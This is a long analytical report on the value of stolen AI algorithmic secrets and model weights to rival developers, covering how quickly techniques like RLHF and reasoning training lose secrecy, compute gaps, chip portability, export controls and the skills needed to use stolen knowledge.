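The example of someone stealing RLHF before publication shows that a technique can stay useful for much longer than it stays secret. A paper published the core technique in June 2017, after testing it on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI described its use in the language model InstructGPT in March 2022, and developers still train models on human preferences. If a thief had taken the idea in early 2017, it would have stayed secret for only a few more months, although it remained useful for nearly a decade. RAND's report says that the thief's advantage would have compounded across every later generation of models. That is right only for as long as rivals lacked the technique, because after publication their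 models could improve in the same way.

### Techniques that lasted

The Transformer's basic design has lasted longer than most of its details. Developers have since changed its activation functions, its normalisation and its method of encoding word order. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested such changes and found that they saved only modest amounts of compute, while common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. A thief who stole only the basic design would have got most of the value.

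Rules for dividing compute between model size and data have changed more often. In January 2020, OpenAI published a scaling paper that encouraged developers to build very large models. DeepMind corrected this in March 2022 with its Chinchilla paper, and less than a year later Meta departed from Chinchilla's advice with LLaMA. A rival that had copied OpenAI's rule in 2020 would have copied its mistake too. Developers still use the method behind all three decisions, which is to train a series of small models and extrapolate to a large one. OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the Chinchilla secret, so stealing it from any of the three companies would have helped outsiders but not the other two.

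Mixture of experts became more important in the years after it was published. Researchers at Google published the modern version in January 2017, yet developers were still making different choices about it in 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 used it and Llama 3.1 405B did not. Because the method was public, a developer by then could keep secret only how to make it work well in a large training run.

These examples probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because outsiders can only trace techniques that eventually became public.

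### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are the best-documented recent case of a major secret. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI was starting to experiment in 2020 with giving models extra computation when they are used, and began developing the idea of reasoning in earnest in 2021. Part of the idea was public by January 2022, when Google researchers showed that models did better on hard problems if prompted to work through them in steps. OpenAI wanted the model to learn for itself which steps helped.

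In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems and had made some researchers very optimistic. The story, which RNZ reprinted as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), did not describe the method, and Reuters could not verify the claims. No competitor released a comparable model in the next ten months. Buck Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew how to do it.

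OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. On that year's AIME mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had used reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, and that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the full chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outsiders were left to guess at the method. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning written by people.

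DeepSeek showed on 20 January 2025 that a developer could do without such examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started with its existing base model, V3, and had it write 16 answers to each question. A simple program checked whether each answer was correct and in the right format. DeepSeek then scored the answers against one another:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one answer, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other twelve earn 0. Each right answer then gets a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with positive scores and less likely to write the others.

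After 10,400 rounds of this, or about 5.3 million answers, the model's AIME score had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The output of this version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek made the final R1 by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then alternating reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in total. Its much more speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as many. Most of R1's operations went into its base model, V3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* put R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pretraining V3. DeepSeek later gave a lower figure of 147,000 GPU-hours, worth $294,000, for all the work that turned V3 into R1. That is about 5% of the GPU-hours for V3. Training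 R1-Zero took just over eight days on 512 chips.

OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying those models' reasoning but acknowledged that V3's web training data would have included some AI-generated text. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper, couldn't rule out copying but thought, based on other labs' replications, that R1's training recipe probably worked without it.

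The recipe for reasoning training was valuable because it took little compute to apply. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, reasoning training probably added less than 20% to a model's training compute, for a gain equivalent to roughly ten times as much pretraining. Estimates of that gain range from 1 to 100 times, depending on the model and test. In the one case where Epoch AI could separate the effect of the training from the effect of letting the model think for longer, about half of the gain came from longer thinking, which would require a thief to use extra compute for every answer.

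A thief who took a working recipe in November 2023 would have had it 14 months before DeepSeek published one. A thief who took it the day before OpenAI announced o1 would have had a lead of about four months, and by February 2025 the recipe would have been worthless as a secret. The technique became more important over the same period. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), o1 could spend seconds on a problem, o3 could spend minutes, and the systems of 2026 could spend days or weeks.

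### How secrets build on one another

A developer can reuse a technique in later models. If a stolen technique halves the compute needed for a given result, and the thief later finds another that cuts the remaining compute by a third, the thief needs only a third of the original compute. This is a threefold gain in efficiency (2 × 1.5 = 3). A rival that made the second discovery without the theft would gain only 1.5-fold, so the stolen technique still doubles the thief's efficiency in the later model.

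The gains from stolen and newer techniques multiply only when the techniques do different jobs. If a new optimiser with a multiplier of 1.8 replaces a stolen one with a multiplier of 1.5, the thief's multiplier is 1.8, not 2.7. Techniques overlap a good deal when they are tested together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that combined techniques gave about two thirds of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale, but nobody has published a similar test at the frontier.

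Techniques can also interfere with each other, as DeepSeek found when it combined reasoning training with RLHF. When it rewarded the model for answers that a second model judged helpful, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. A thief who had stolen the two methods separately would still have had to discover this problem.

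A secret can speed up the search for the next one by letting researchers run experiments with less compute. If a technique halves the compute each test needs, the same chips can run twice as many tests. A secret can also produce a better tool for research. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an early version of R1, which it had built on an older model, V2.5. So reasoning training had already improved one of the company's ordinary models before the public knew about R1.

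OpenAI now uses its models more directly. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday, and that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. These figures measure effort, so they don't show how many discoveries the agents made possible. Most of the evidence that secrets help to find other secrets has the same limitation, and it is much weaker than the evidence that separate techniques add to one another.

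### One theft or a continuing leak

Suppose again that a leader has 100 units of compute and a rival has 50, and that the leader's algorithms are three times as efficient. The leader starts with 300 units of effective compute and the rival with 50. Both improve their algorithms threefold a year, so the leader's algorithms are a year ahead, which is longer than most estimates of the real lead. Neither buys more chips, and each needs three months to turn a new technique into a finished model.

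The table shows the effective compute behind the rival's best model. It leaves out paid access and open-weight models, which would make stolen weights lose their value sooner.

| Months | Leader | Rival, no theft | Steals weights once | Steals secrets once | Continuing leak of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 50 | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 395 | 66 | 300 | 197 | 197 |
| 6 | 520 | 87 | 300 | 197 | 260 |
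| 12 | 900 | 150 | 300 | 197 | 450 |
| 18 | 1,559 | 260 | 300 | 260 | 779 |
| 24 | 2,700 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 1,350 |

In this example, the stolen weights are the best thing to have for about the first seven and a half months. After that, a rival with a continuing leak of secrets can build a better model than the stolen one, and after 20 months so can a rival that stole nothing. Secrets from a single theft are never enough to build a model as good as the stolen one, because the rival has only half the leader's chips. Those secrets stop giving the rival an advantage after 15 months, when it could have built equally good models without them.

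The same progress in algorithms that makes stolen weights obsolete therefore also dates a single haul of secrets. If the leader is L years ahead and algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, the haul multiplies the rival's efficiency by

G(t) = g<sup>L − t</sup>

where t is the number of years since the theft. G reaches 1 after L years. With a continuing leak it stays at g<sup>L</sup>, the private multiplier at the start. For a six-month lead at threefold a year, a single haul is worth a factor of 1.7 at first, 1.3 after three months and nothing after six. The leak is still worth 1.7 in the second year.

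The column for a single theft of secrets depends on the harsh assumption that the rival adds nothing of its own until ordinary progress has caught up with what it stole. If the rival instead improved the stolen algorithms twofold a year, it would have about 660 units after two years, roughly one and a half times as much as without the theft. If it improved them threefold a year, one theft would be as good as a permanent leak. That rate seems unlikely for a rival with half the leader's chips, since it can run fewer experiments. Epoch AI also doubts that poorer companies can innovate faster than richer ones.

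A real leak would also be incomplete. Shlegeris thinks that a technical employee learns more than half, but not all, of what separates a well-connected outsider from the chief executive. If a leak passed on half of the leader's advantage on a logarithmic scale, the rival would have about 780 units after two years, still much more than the 450 it would have after one theft of either kind.

A thief who could take every new model's weights would do even better, matching the leader's 2,700 units at the end of the two years. But the thief would need to copy a very large file each time, and would be left with its own outdated methods if the access ended. In this example, continuing access matters more than whether the thief takes weights or secrets.

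### Would rivals have found the ideas anyway?

Even a continuing leak saves rivals little if they soon discover most techniques themselves, and there is good evidence that they do. In the same month as R1, *T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) described another way to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning, developed at Tsinghua University and Zhipu. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of its announcement. McGrew recalls reading academic papers while at OpenAI and realising that they had rediscovered something the company had found long before.

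In a similar case, a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. The team knew only the broad outline of the design. Its program scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used about half as much compute.

But the academic team and the companies that followed o1 knew that someone had already succeeded. Before September 2024, competitors had only rumours about Q*, and OpenAI stayed ahead for ten months. A thief who learned only that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked might have saved a capable rival most of that time, even without any of the code. Chinchilla is a better example of rivals making the same discovery without an announcement.

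A few months can also matter a great deal when a technique is new. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this kind of reinforcement learning was enough to get "huge gains". OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as it had for o1, though that figure almost certainly counts only the reasoning stage. It had already announced o3 when DeepSeek caught up with o1. A rival that had stolen the method a year earlier could have made those cheap improvements at the same time as OpenAI.

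Shlegeris suspects that companies now have fewer secrets as important as Chinchilla or early reasoning training, partly because competition makes them release new models quickly. McGrew argues that the simple ideas in reasoning have run out and that people outside the leading companies probably no longer see the refinements that insiders are working on. If both are right, the typical secret will be worth less than o1's method was, but an announcement will also reveal less of it.

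## How much does a stolen recipe depend on the thief's own computing power?

A stolen recipe makes the thief's own computers more productive, so its value depends on how many the thief has. If the stolen secrets have a compute multiplier of m, the thief's effective compute rises from A × C to m × A × C, a gain of

(m − 1) × A × C

A thief with twice as much compute therefore gains twice as much from the same secrets. Secrets and chips are what economists call complements, because the secrets also make chips more useful: each new chip adds m times as much effective compute as it would have before the theft.

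### A large rival and a small group

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and algorithms three times as efficient as the published ones. A rival company has 10 units and a small group has 0.01, and both use published algorithms. Each then steals all of the leader's secrets and can use them fully.

| Thief | Compute | Effective compute before | Effective compute after | Leader's advantage before | Leader's advantage after |
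|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30:1 | 10:1 |
| Small group | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 30,000:1 | 10,000:1 |

Both thieves have tripled their effective compute, but the rival has gained 20 units of it and the small group only 0.02. The small group still cannot train a frontier model, and would benefit more from stolen post-training and inference techniques.

The difference is larger if the leader's techniques work better at scale, as the Transformer did. Suppose the multiplier is 3 for the leader and falls by a factor of 1.6 with each tenfold drop in compute. The rival's multiplier is then about 1.9, which leaves the leader about 16 times ahead instead of 10. The small group's multiplier is below 1, so on its few chips the leader's techniques would do worse than the published ones.

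A rich thief could probably gain a lot even from minor secrets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2025. MiniMax spent $141 million in a year. If MiniMax stole a six-month lead that made its compute 1.7 times as effective, it would gain the equivalent of about $99 million of compute. A company with Anthropic's budget would gain about as much from secrets that made its compute only 1.02 times as effective. Such a company would already know more of what it stole, but it could still gain more than MiniMax from the small part that was new.

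### The experiments a thief can skip

Stolen secrets can also save a thief much of the compute needed for research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three companies spent on the final training runs of their released models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total spending ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
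| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. The last column shows the most a thief could save by paying only for the final runs. A real thief would save less because it would still need training data and have to test the recipe on its own equipment.

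Even a partial saving could help the rival more than the gain in efficiency. Suppose the leader above uses 10 of its 100 units of compute on a final run, and the rival uses 1.2 of its 10. Because the leader's algorithms are three times as efficient, it puts 25 times as much effective compute into its model. If the rival steals the secrets and can skip half of its other work, it can use 5.6 units on the final run. With the stolen algorithms, that gives it 16.8 units of effective compute against the leader's 30, so the leader's advantage in that one model falls to 1.8:1. The rival would still have much less compute for finding the next improvement and for serving customers.

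Companies that learn from the frontier by legal means don't seem to skip much of this experimentation. Denain and Wu expected companies further behind to spend a larger share on final training runs, since they can see what has worked for others. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and without its video models MiniMax's share would also be about 12%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. It is even weaker evidence about theft, because a thief with a leading company's full experimental records would know far more than a competitor that had only read its papers and used its models.

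Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, found that many successful techniques took surprisingly little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on a single machine with eight chips, about a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek needed to train R1.

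Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so a short test was enough. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for splitting the memory needed for training among many chips, was developed on a cluster about as fast as 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and a similar share with no more than eight H100s. If that were all the compute needed, a rival with a modest cluster could find many of these techniques itself, and stealing them would save it little compute.

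But Barnett leaves out failed experiments and much of the later large-scale testing, both of which Denain and Wu included in the spending they measured. The two findings are consistent if a successful idea costs little to test and most of the money goes on finding out which ideas succeed. A thief would then save the most by learning which ideas the leader kept and which it rejected after large tests. The savings are probably growing. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing speed a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year. Barnett's list also excludes techniques that closed developers kept secret, which are the ones a thief would want.

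### Moving a recipe to different chips

A multiplier of m assumes that the recipe runs as well on the thief's chips as on the leader's. Training uses only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the stolen recipe uses a share u of that speed and the thief's own methods use a share u₀, the thief really gets a multiplier of

m × u / u₀

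*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The institute's engineers started with an open-source recipe that used 11.67% of the chips' theoretical speed and reworked it to reach 34.22%. A thief whose own methods already ran at 34.22% would at first gain almost nothing from a recipe with a multiplier of 3 that ran at 11.67%, because 3 × 11.67 / 34.22 is 1.02.

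Communication between chips took up about half of the working time the engineers measured. Another bottleneck was the model's sparse attention, which picks out the relevant parts of a long text. On the Ascend chips, this step spent most of its time moving scattered pieces of data, while the arithmetic units were nearly idle. The engineers changed how they divided the model among the chips and rewrote many of the kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations. They also built an AI agent to tune kernels, so this kind of work may soon take less effort.

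Some parts of a recipe are much easier to move to different chips than others. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), which describes a model for understanding and generating images, reports that importing one ready-made module redirected most of the calls written for Nvidia's software. But the developers had to rebuild the mixture-of-experts code because it relied on a kernel written for Nvidia-style chips. The choice of training data and the order of the training stages should carry over with little change.

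Chinese developers can now train very large models entirely on domestic chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes models that China Telecom trained on Ascend chips, including one with more than a trillion parameters. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports that the delivery company trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on more than 35 trillion tokens without going back to an earlier saved version. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* reports that memory was the main bottleneck, and Meituan designed the model's attention method to read memory in long, predictable stretches. A recipe stolen from a company that uses Nvidia chips wouldn't include adjustments like these.

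Domestic chips are also much slower for training. Ryan Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does as much training work as eight to ten Huawei Ascend chips. By these figures, 50,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT chips could pretrain a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. A large company could accept that delay, since many secrets stay useful for longer than 49 days. A group with 1,000 of the Ascend chips would need nearly seven years, and the recipe would be long out of date by then.

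The penalty for using Chinese chips may shrink. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek also released its software for running models on Ascend chips, according to Chu (2026) in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

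A thief with Nvidia chips would have less trouble using a recipe written for Nvidia hardware, but not every American company relies on Nvidia. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and both design their own AI chips. Code tuned for those chips would need rework in China, where ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found none.

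### How large is the compute gap?

Estimates of the gap in computing power between China and its competitors depend on what they count. Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the theoretical speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 23 million. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million, roughly an eighth of the world's total, though the number could be from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*, 2026), which is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

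| What is compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Huawei's and Nvidia's chip output in 2026 | 26:1 |
| Chips owned by Chinese companies and by everyone else, end of 2025 | about 18:1 |
| Compute available to China and to everyone else, including rented and smuggled chips | about 7:1 |
| R&D compute spending of MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and of Anthropic | about 11:1 |
| Horinger and Colossus 2 | 14:1 |

ChinaTalk's estimate gives the smallest gap, mainly because more than a third of the compute it counts for China is rented abroad by Chinese companies. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use this rented compute for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel long distances. One reader objected that the delay shouldn't matter, which seems right for a run that stays within one data centre.

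For a company that has stolen a recipe, the gap in R&D compute spending matters most, because R&D compute is used for both experiments and training. A gap of ten times or more is a fair assumption for a single Chinese company facing an American leader, though a government that pooled the country's chips could narrow it. The gap will probably grow. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, and estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

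### Do leaked secrets undo export controls?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If secrets are worth at least a tenfold increase in compute, as Aschenbrenner thought, a leak would more than cancel the effect of these controls. Barnett adds that the controls are unlikely to slow a rival's own algorithmic research, because the rival already has enough chips for the experiments. On current trends, developing the median algorithmic innovation would take about 1,000 H100s in 2028, far fewer than China has.

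In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, ChinaTalk editor Jordan Schneider argues that compute will matter more in the long run, because countries can steal weights and copy methods but still differ in how much AI they can run. He puts that gap at 10 or 12 to 1. Epoch AI has similar doubts about copying and adds that the leaders can copy their rivals' published methods in return.

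The two sides disagree partly about the size of the secrets. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as the rival, and that without controls it would have a third of that advantage. The secrets are worth a factor of 1.7, as for a six-month lead. The leader's advantage in effective compute is then:

| | Secrets safe | Secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|
| With export controls | 17:1 | 10:1 |
| Without export controls | 5.7:1 | 3.3:1 |

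The controls triple the leader's advantage whether or not the secrets leak. To cancel that effect, a leak would have to give a rival a threefold gain, and the leader's present lead in algorithms seems too short for that. The greater worry is that a thief could skip experiments, which could let a rival come close to the leader's current model even with a tenth of the chips.

The answer also depends on what the controls are for. Controls meant to keep American developers ahead still work after a leak, but a leak can defeat controls meant to keep a rival from ever reaching a certain dangerous ability. Suppose that ability takes 20 units of effective compute. A rival with 10 units of compute and published algorithms can't reach it, but stolen algorithms that triple its effective compute would give it 30 units, which is enough.

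A leak also makes relaxing the export controls more harmful, because the buyer can get more out of every chip sold afterwards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. By ChinaTalk's method, the sale would slightly more than double China's compute, a larger gain than the 1.7-fold improvement from stealing a six-month lead. With both the chips and the secrets, China's effective compute would rise about 3.5-fold.

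## What skills does a rival need to use stolen knowledge?

A rival with plenty of chips may still lack people who can use stolen algorithmic secrets to build a working model. It needs what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, understand it and use it.

### Why companies have to do research in order to learn

The idea comes from the American researchers Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), they argued that research produces new knowledge and also teaches a company enough to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they traced this ability mainly to what people already know. They cited an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned another language, Pascal.

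Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, write the core of the 1989 model as

y = X × γ(x, δ)

Here X is rivals' research, x is the company's own research, and y is the part of X the company can use. The difficulty of learning, δ, runs from 0 (effortless) to 1 (impossible). The company's absorptive capacity, γ, is a share between 0 and 1 that rises with x and falls as δ rises. Its production costs fall as x + βy grows, where β is the value of usable outside research relative to the company's own.

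A theft gives a rival access to more outside research (X) but doesn't change the share of it the rival can use (γ). If the leader's secrets amount to 100 units of research, a rival with a γ of 0.8 can use 80 of them and a rival with a γ of 0.1 can use only 10. Leahy and Neary object that γ in this model doesn't depend on how much outside research there is. The formula implies that a small team that stole ten times as many documents could use ten times as much research, which is implausible if the team was already struggling to use the first batch.

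Cohen and Levinthal could not measure absorptive capacity directly, so they tested one of its consequences. If companies do research partly to learn, they should do more of it when useful outside knowledge is hard to learn. They combined data on the research spending of 1,719 business units in 318 American firms from 1975 to 1977 with a survey in which research managers rated how relevant 11 sciences were to their industry. They assumed that companies find basic sciences such as physics harder to learn from than applied ones such as metallurgy, which are closer to their needs. Each extra point of relevance was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales for a basic science, and lower by about 0.08% of sales for an applied one.

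Computer science was an exception among the applied sciences, because companies that depended on it spent on research as though it were a basic science. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that the field was moving so fast that companies needed more research to keep up. That explanation would apply at least as strongly to AI today.

This evidence is old and indirect, but later work is consistent with it. Leahy and Neary cite a 1998 study by Blomström and Kokko, who found that local companies learned most from foreign-owned ones when the technological gap between them was smallest.

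### From stolen documents to a trained model

A thief first has to work out which of perhaps thousands of documents matter. The leader's files will include abandoned ideas, outdated settings and early results that turned out to be wrong. Someone who trains models for a living can often tell these apart from the methods the company uses, but an intelligence officer usually can't. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", specialists who translate outside knowledge for their colleagues, and point out that the colleagues also need enough background to follow. They recommend exposing many people to a piece of knowledge when nobody knows in advance where it will be useful, but a thief who wants to hide the theft has good reason to show it to only a few.

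Next, the thief has to get the code running. A training program depends on other software the company wrote for itself, such as tools to load data, divide the work among chips and restart after a failure. If the thief copied only part of the code, its engineers must write replacements for the rest. Even with all of it, they have to make it work on a different cluster.

The rival then has to adjust the stolen training settings to suit its own model and data. A learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) that works for the leader may make the rival's training slow or unstable. A rival with fewer chips would probably train a smaller model, and the best settings change with size. The stolen recipe gives it good starting values, and records of the leader's small-scale tests would show how to adjust them. Without those records, the rival has to run the tests itself.

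Finally, the rival needs people who can work out why a training run has failed. If the loss suddenly rises two weeks into training, the cause could be a faulty chip, bad text, a mistake in the rewritten code or a setting that doesn't suit the new data. The leader's engineers have probably seen most of these problems before and can help each other diagnose them. The rival can't consult those engineers, so stolen training logs could be very valuable. If the rival trains on similar data, it could compare its loss with the leader's to find where the two begin to differ.

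A rival could try to hire people with the skills it lacks. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that this works quickly, because new technical staff take a long time to become useful and can learn much of what they need only by working in the organisation. Their argument is weaker for someone hired from the leading company, who brings some of the secrets and the skill to use them. But Epoch AI notes that leading companies pay more. Junior research scientists earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there.

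### Running stolen weights takes less skill

Cohen and Levinthal also consider an extreme case in which anyone can use outside knowledge without special expertise, so a company's own research makes no difference to how much it can absorb. Stolen weights come fairly close to this case if the thief also has the code to run them. The thief needs engineers who can run a large model across many chips and fine-tune it, but they don't need to know why the developer built it that way. Perplexity, for example, could adapt DeepSeek's R1 without having worked out how to train it.

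People had trouble getting Google's Gemma to run properly, which suggests that an unfamiliar design makes a model harder to run. A participant in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* thought that a language model might still work with the wrong mathematical function between its layers. That would help a thief, but a mistake could also make the model slightly worse without anyone noticing. If the model is on sale, the thief can check for this by asking the stolen copy and the developer's service the same questions. If the model is unreleased, the thief would need the developer's test results for comparison.

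The evidence about Gemma comes from one forum answer, and users eventually got the model working. According to the same discussion, the architecture isn't too hard to work out for a thief who has also taken part of the code.

### How the runners-up rebuilt AlphaFold 2

Skilled people can get far with an incomplete description of a method. For example, an academic team nearly matched AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind had published its full details. DeepMind had won CASP14, a blind test of programs that predict protein shapes, and presented its approach at the conference. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five main ideas from the talk. Two of them were passing information back and forth between a protein's sequence and a map of the distances between its parts, and training the whole system together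 from input to final shape. Epoch AI notes that the team did not know the exact architecture, loss functions or training innovations, which DeepMind published only on the day the team's own paper came out.

Baek and colleagues filled the gaps by experimenting. They tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network and first built a version with two tracks, like DeepMind's. Then they added a third track for the protein's three-dimensional coordinates, which worked better. Their chips didn't have enough memory to train on whole large proteins, so they trained on pieces of up to 260 units. They later found that combining predictions from several pieces was more accurate than predicting the whole protein at once. They had a version running in a continuous public test by 15 May 2021, two months before publication.

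The laboratory had come second to DeepMind at CASP14, so it already had the data, the software and years of experience with the problem. A team without that background would probably have got much less from hearing the same five ideas at the conference.

DeepMind's full recipe would have spared Baek and colleagues many of their experiments, but it might not have closed the remaining gap of about 10 percentage points in accuracy. They thought their hardware might explain some of the gap, along with differences in design and in how much computation each prediction used. DeepMind reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while Baek's program needed about ten minutes on one chip after an hour and a half of searching databases.

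### Can AI agents supply the skill?

AI agents can already do some of the work that a thief would otherwise need engineers to do. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to reproduce one main result from each of 100 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference. The agents had to install the software, fix errors and manage their own computing budget. Another model graded them from their logs and outputs, so an agent couldn't succeed just by reporting the right number.

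| What the paper's authors had released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the model | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| No code, but public data | Write the code from the paper | 15% |

A thief who has only internal documents is in about the same position as the agents in the last row, and one who has also taken the code is closer to those in the second row. The rows cover different papers, though, so missing code may not explain the whole difference. Even when everything was released, the best agent failed on most of the papers, which suggests that getting someone else's code to work is a real obstacle. People also have trouble reproducing papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

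Failed attempts used on average 29% of their budget, so the agents did not fail for lack of computing power. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. An experienced engineer would rarely do that, so a few experts supervising many agents might do far better than the agents alone. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got at least a partial result on 22 of the 33 papers in the middle row, and people could have taken over from there.

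These rates understate what AI can do, because the test left out the strongest models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) makes this point about most such tests. In early 2025, the best agent tested scored 27% at replicating machine-learning papers, compared with 41% for people on the same subset. The review found no later results for that test. Scores rose quickly on tests that researchers repeated with newer models. In October 2024 the top agent scored 17% on MLE-bench, which tests agents on past machine-learning contests, and by February 2026 the record was 64%. Salunkhe and colleagues add that recent models have nearly solved an older test that asked agents to rerun code already known to work.

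AI agents are likely to help first with rebuilding code and running small tests, where a computer can check the result. They will probably help less with deciding which documents matter or working out why an expensive training run failed. A thief who doesn't want to send stolen files to another company could run an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on its own computers. Stolen weights could also supply some of the skill needed to use stolen secrets, if the stolen model is better at engineering than any model the thief can download.

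### Who gains most from a stolen secret?

The rivals that can make the best use of a stolen secret are also the most likely to discover it themselves. The rivals furthest behind, which have the most to learn, are the least able to use what they steal. Economists make the same argument about poor countries. Aghion and Jaravel explain in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that a country far behind can advance quickly by copying, but may need more skilled workers to do it. If it has too few, it falls further behind as the leaders' knowledge grows.

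The private multiplier, g<sup>L</sup>, assumes that a rival L years behind can use everything it steals. If it can absorb only a share a of that lead, the multiplier becomes

M = g<sup>a × L</sup>

Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, and the share falls steadily from 100% for a rival level with the leader to 0% for one three years behind.

| Rival's distance behind | Multiplier if it absorbs everything | Share it can absorb | Multiplier it gets |
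|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 92% | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 83% | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 3 | 67% | 2.1 |
| 18 months | 5.2 | 50% | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 9 | 33% | 2.1 |
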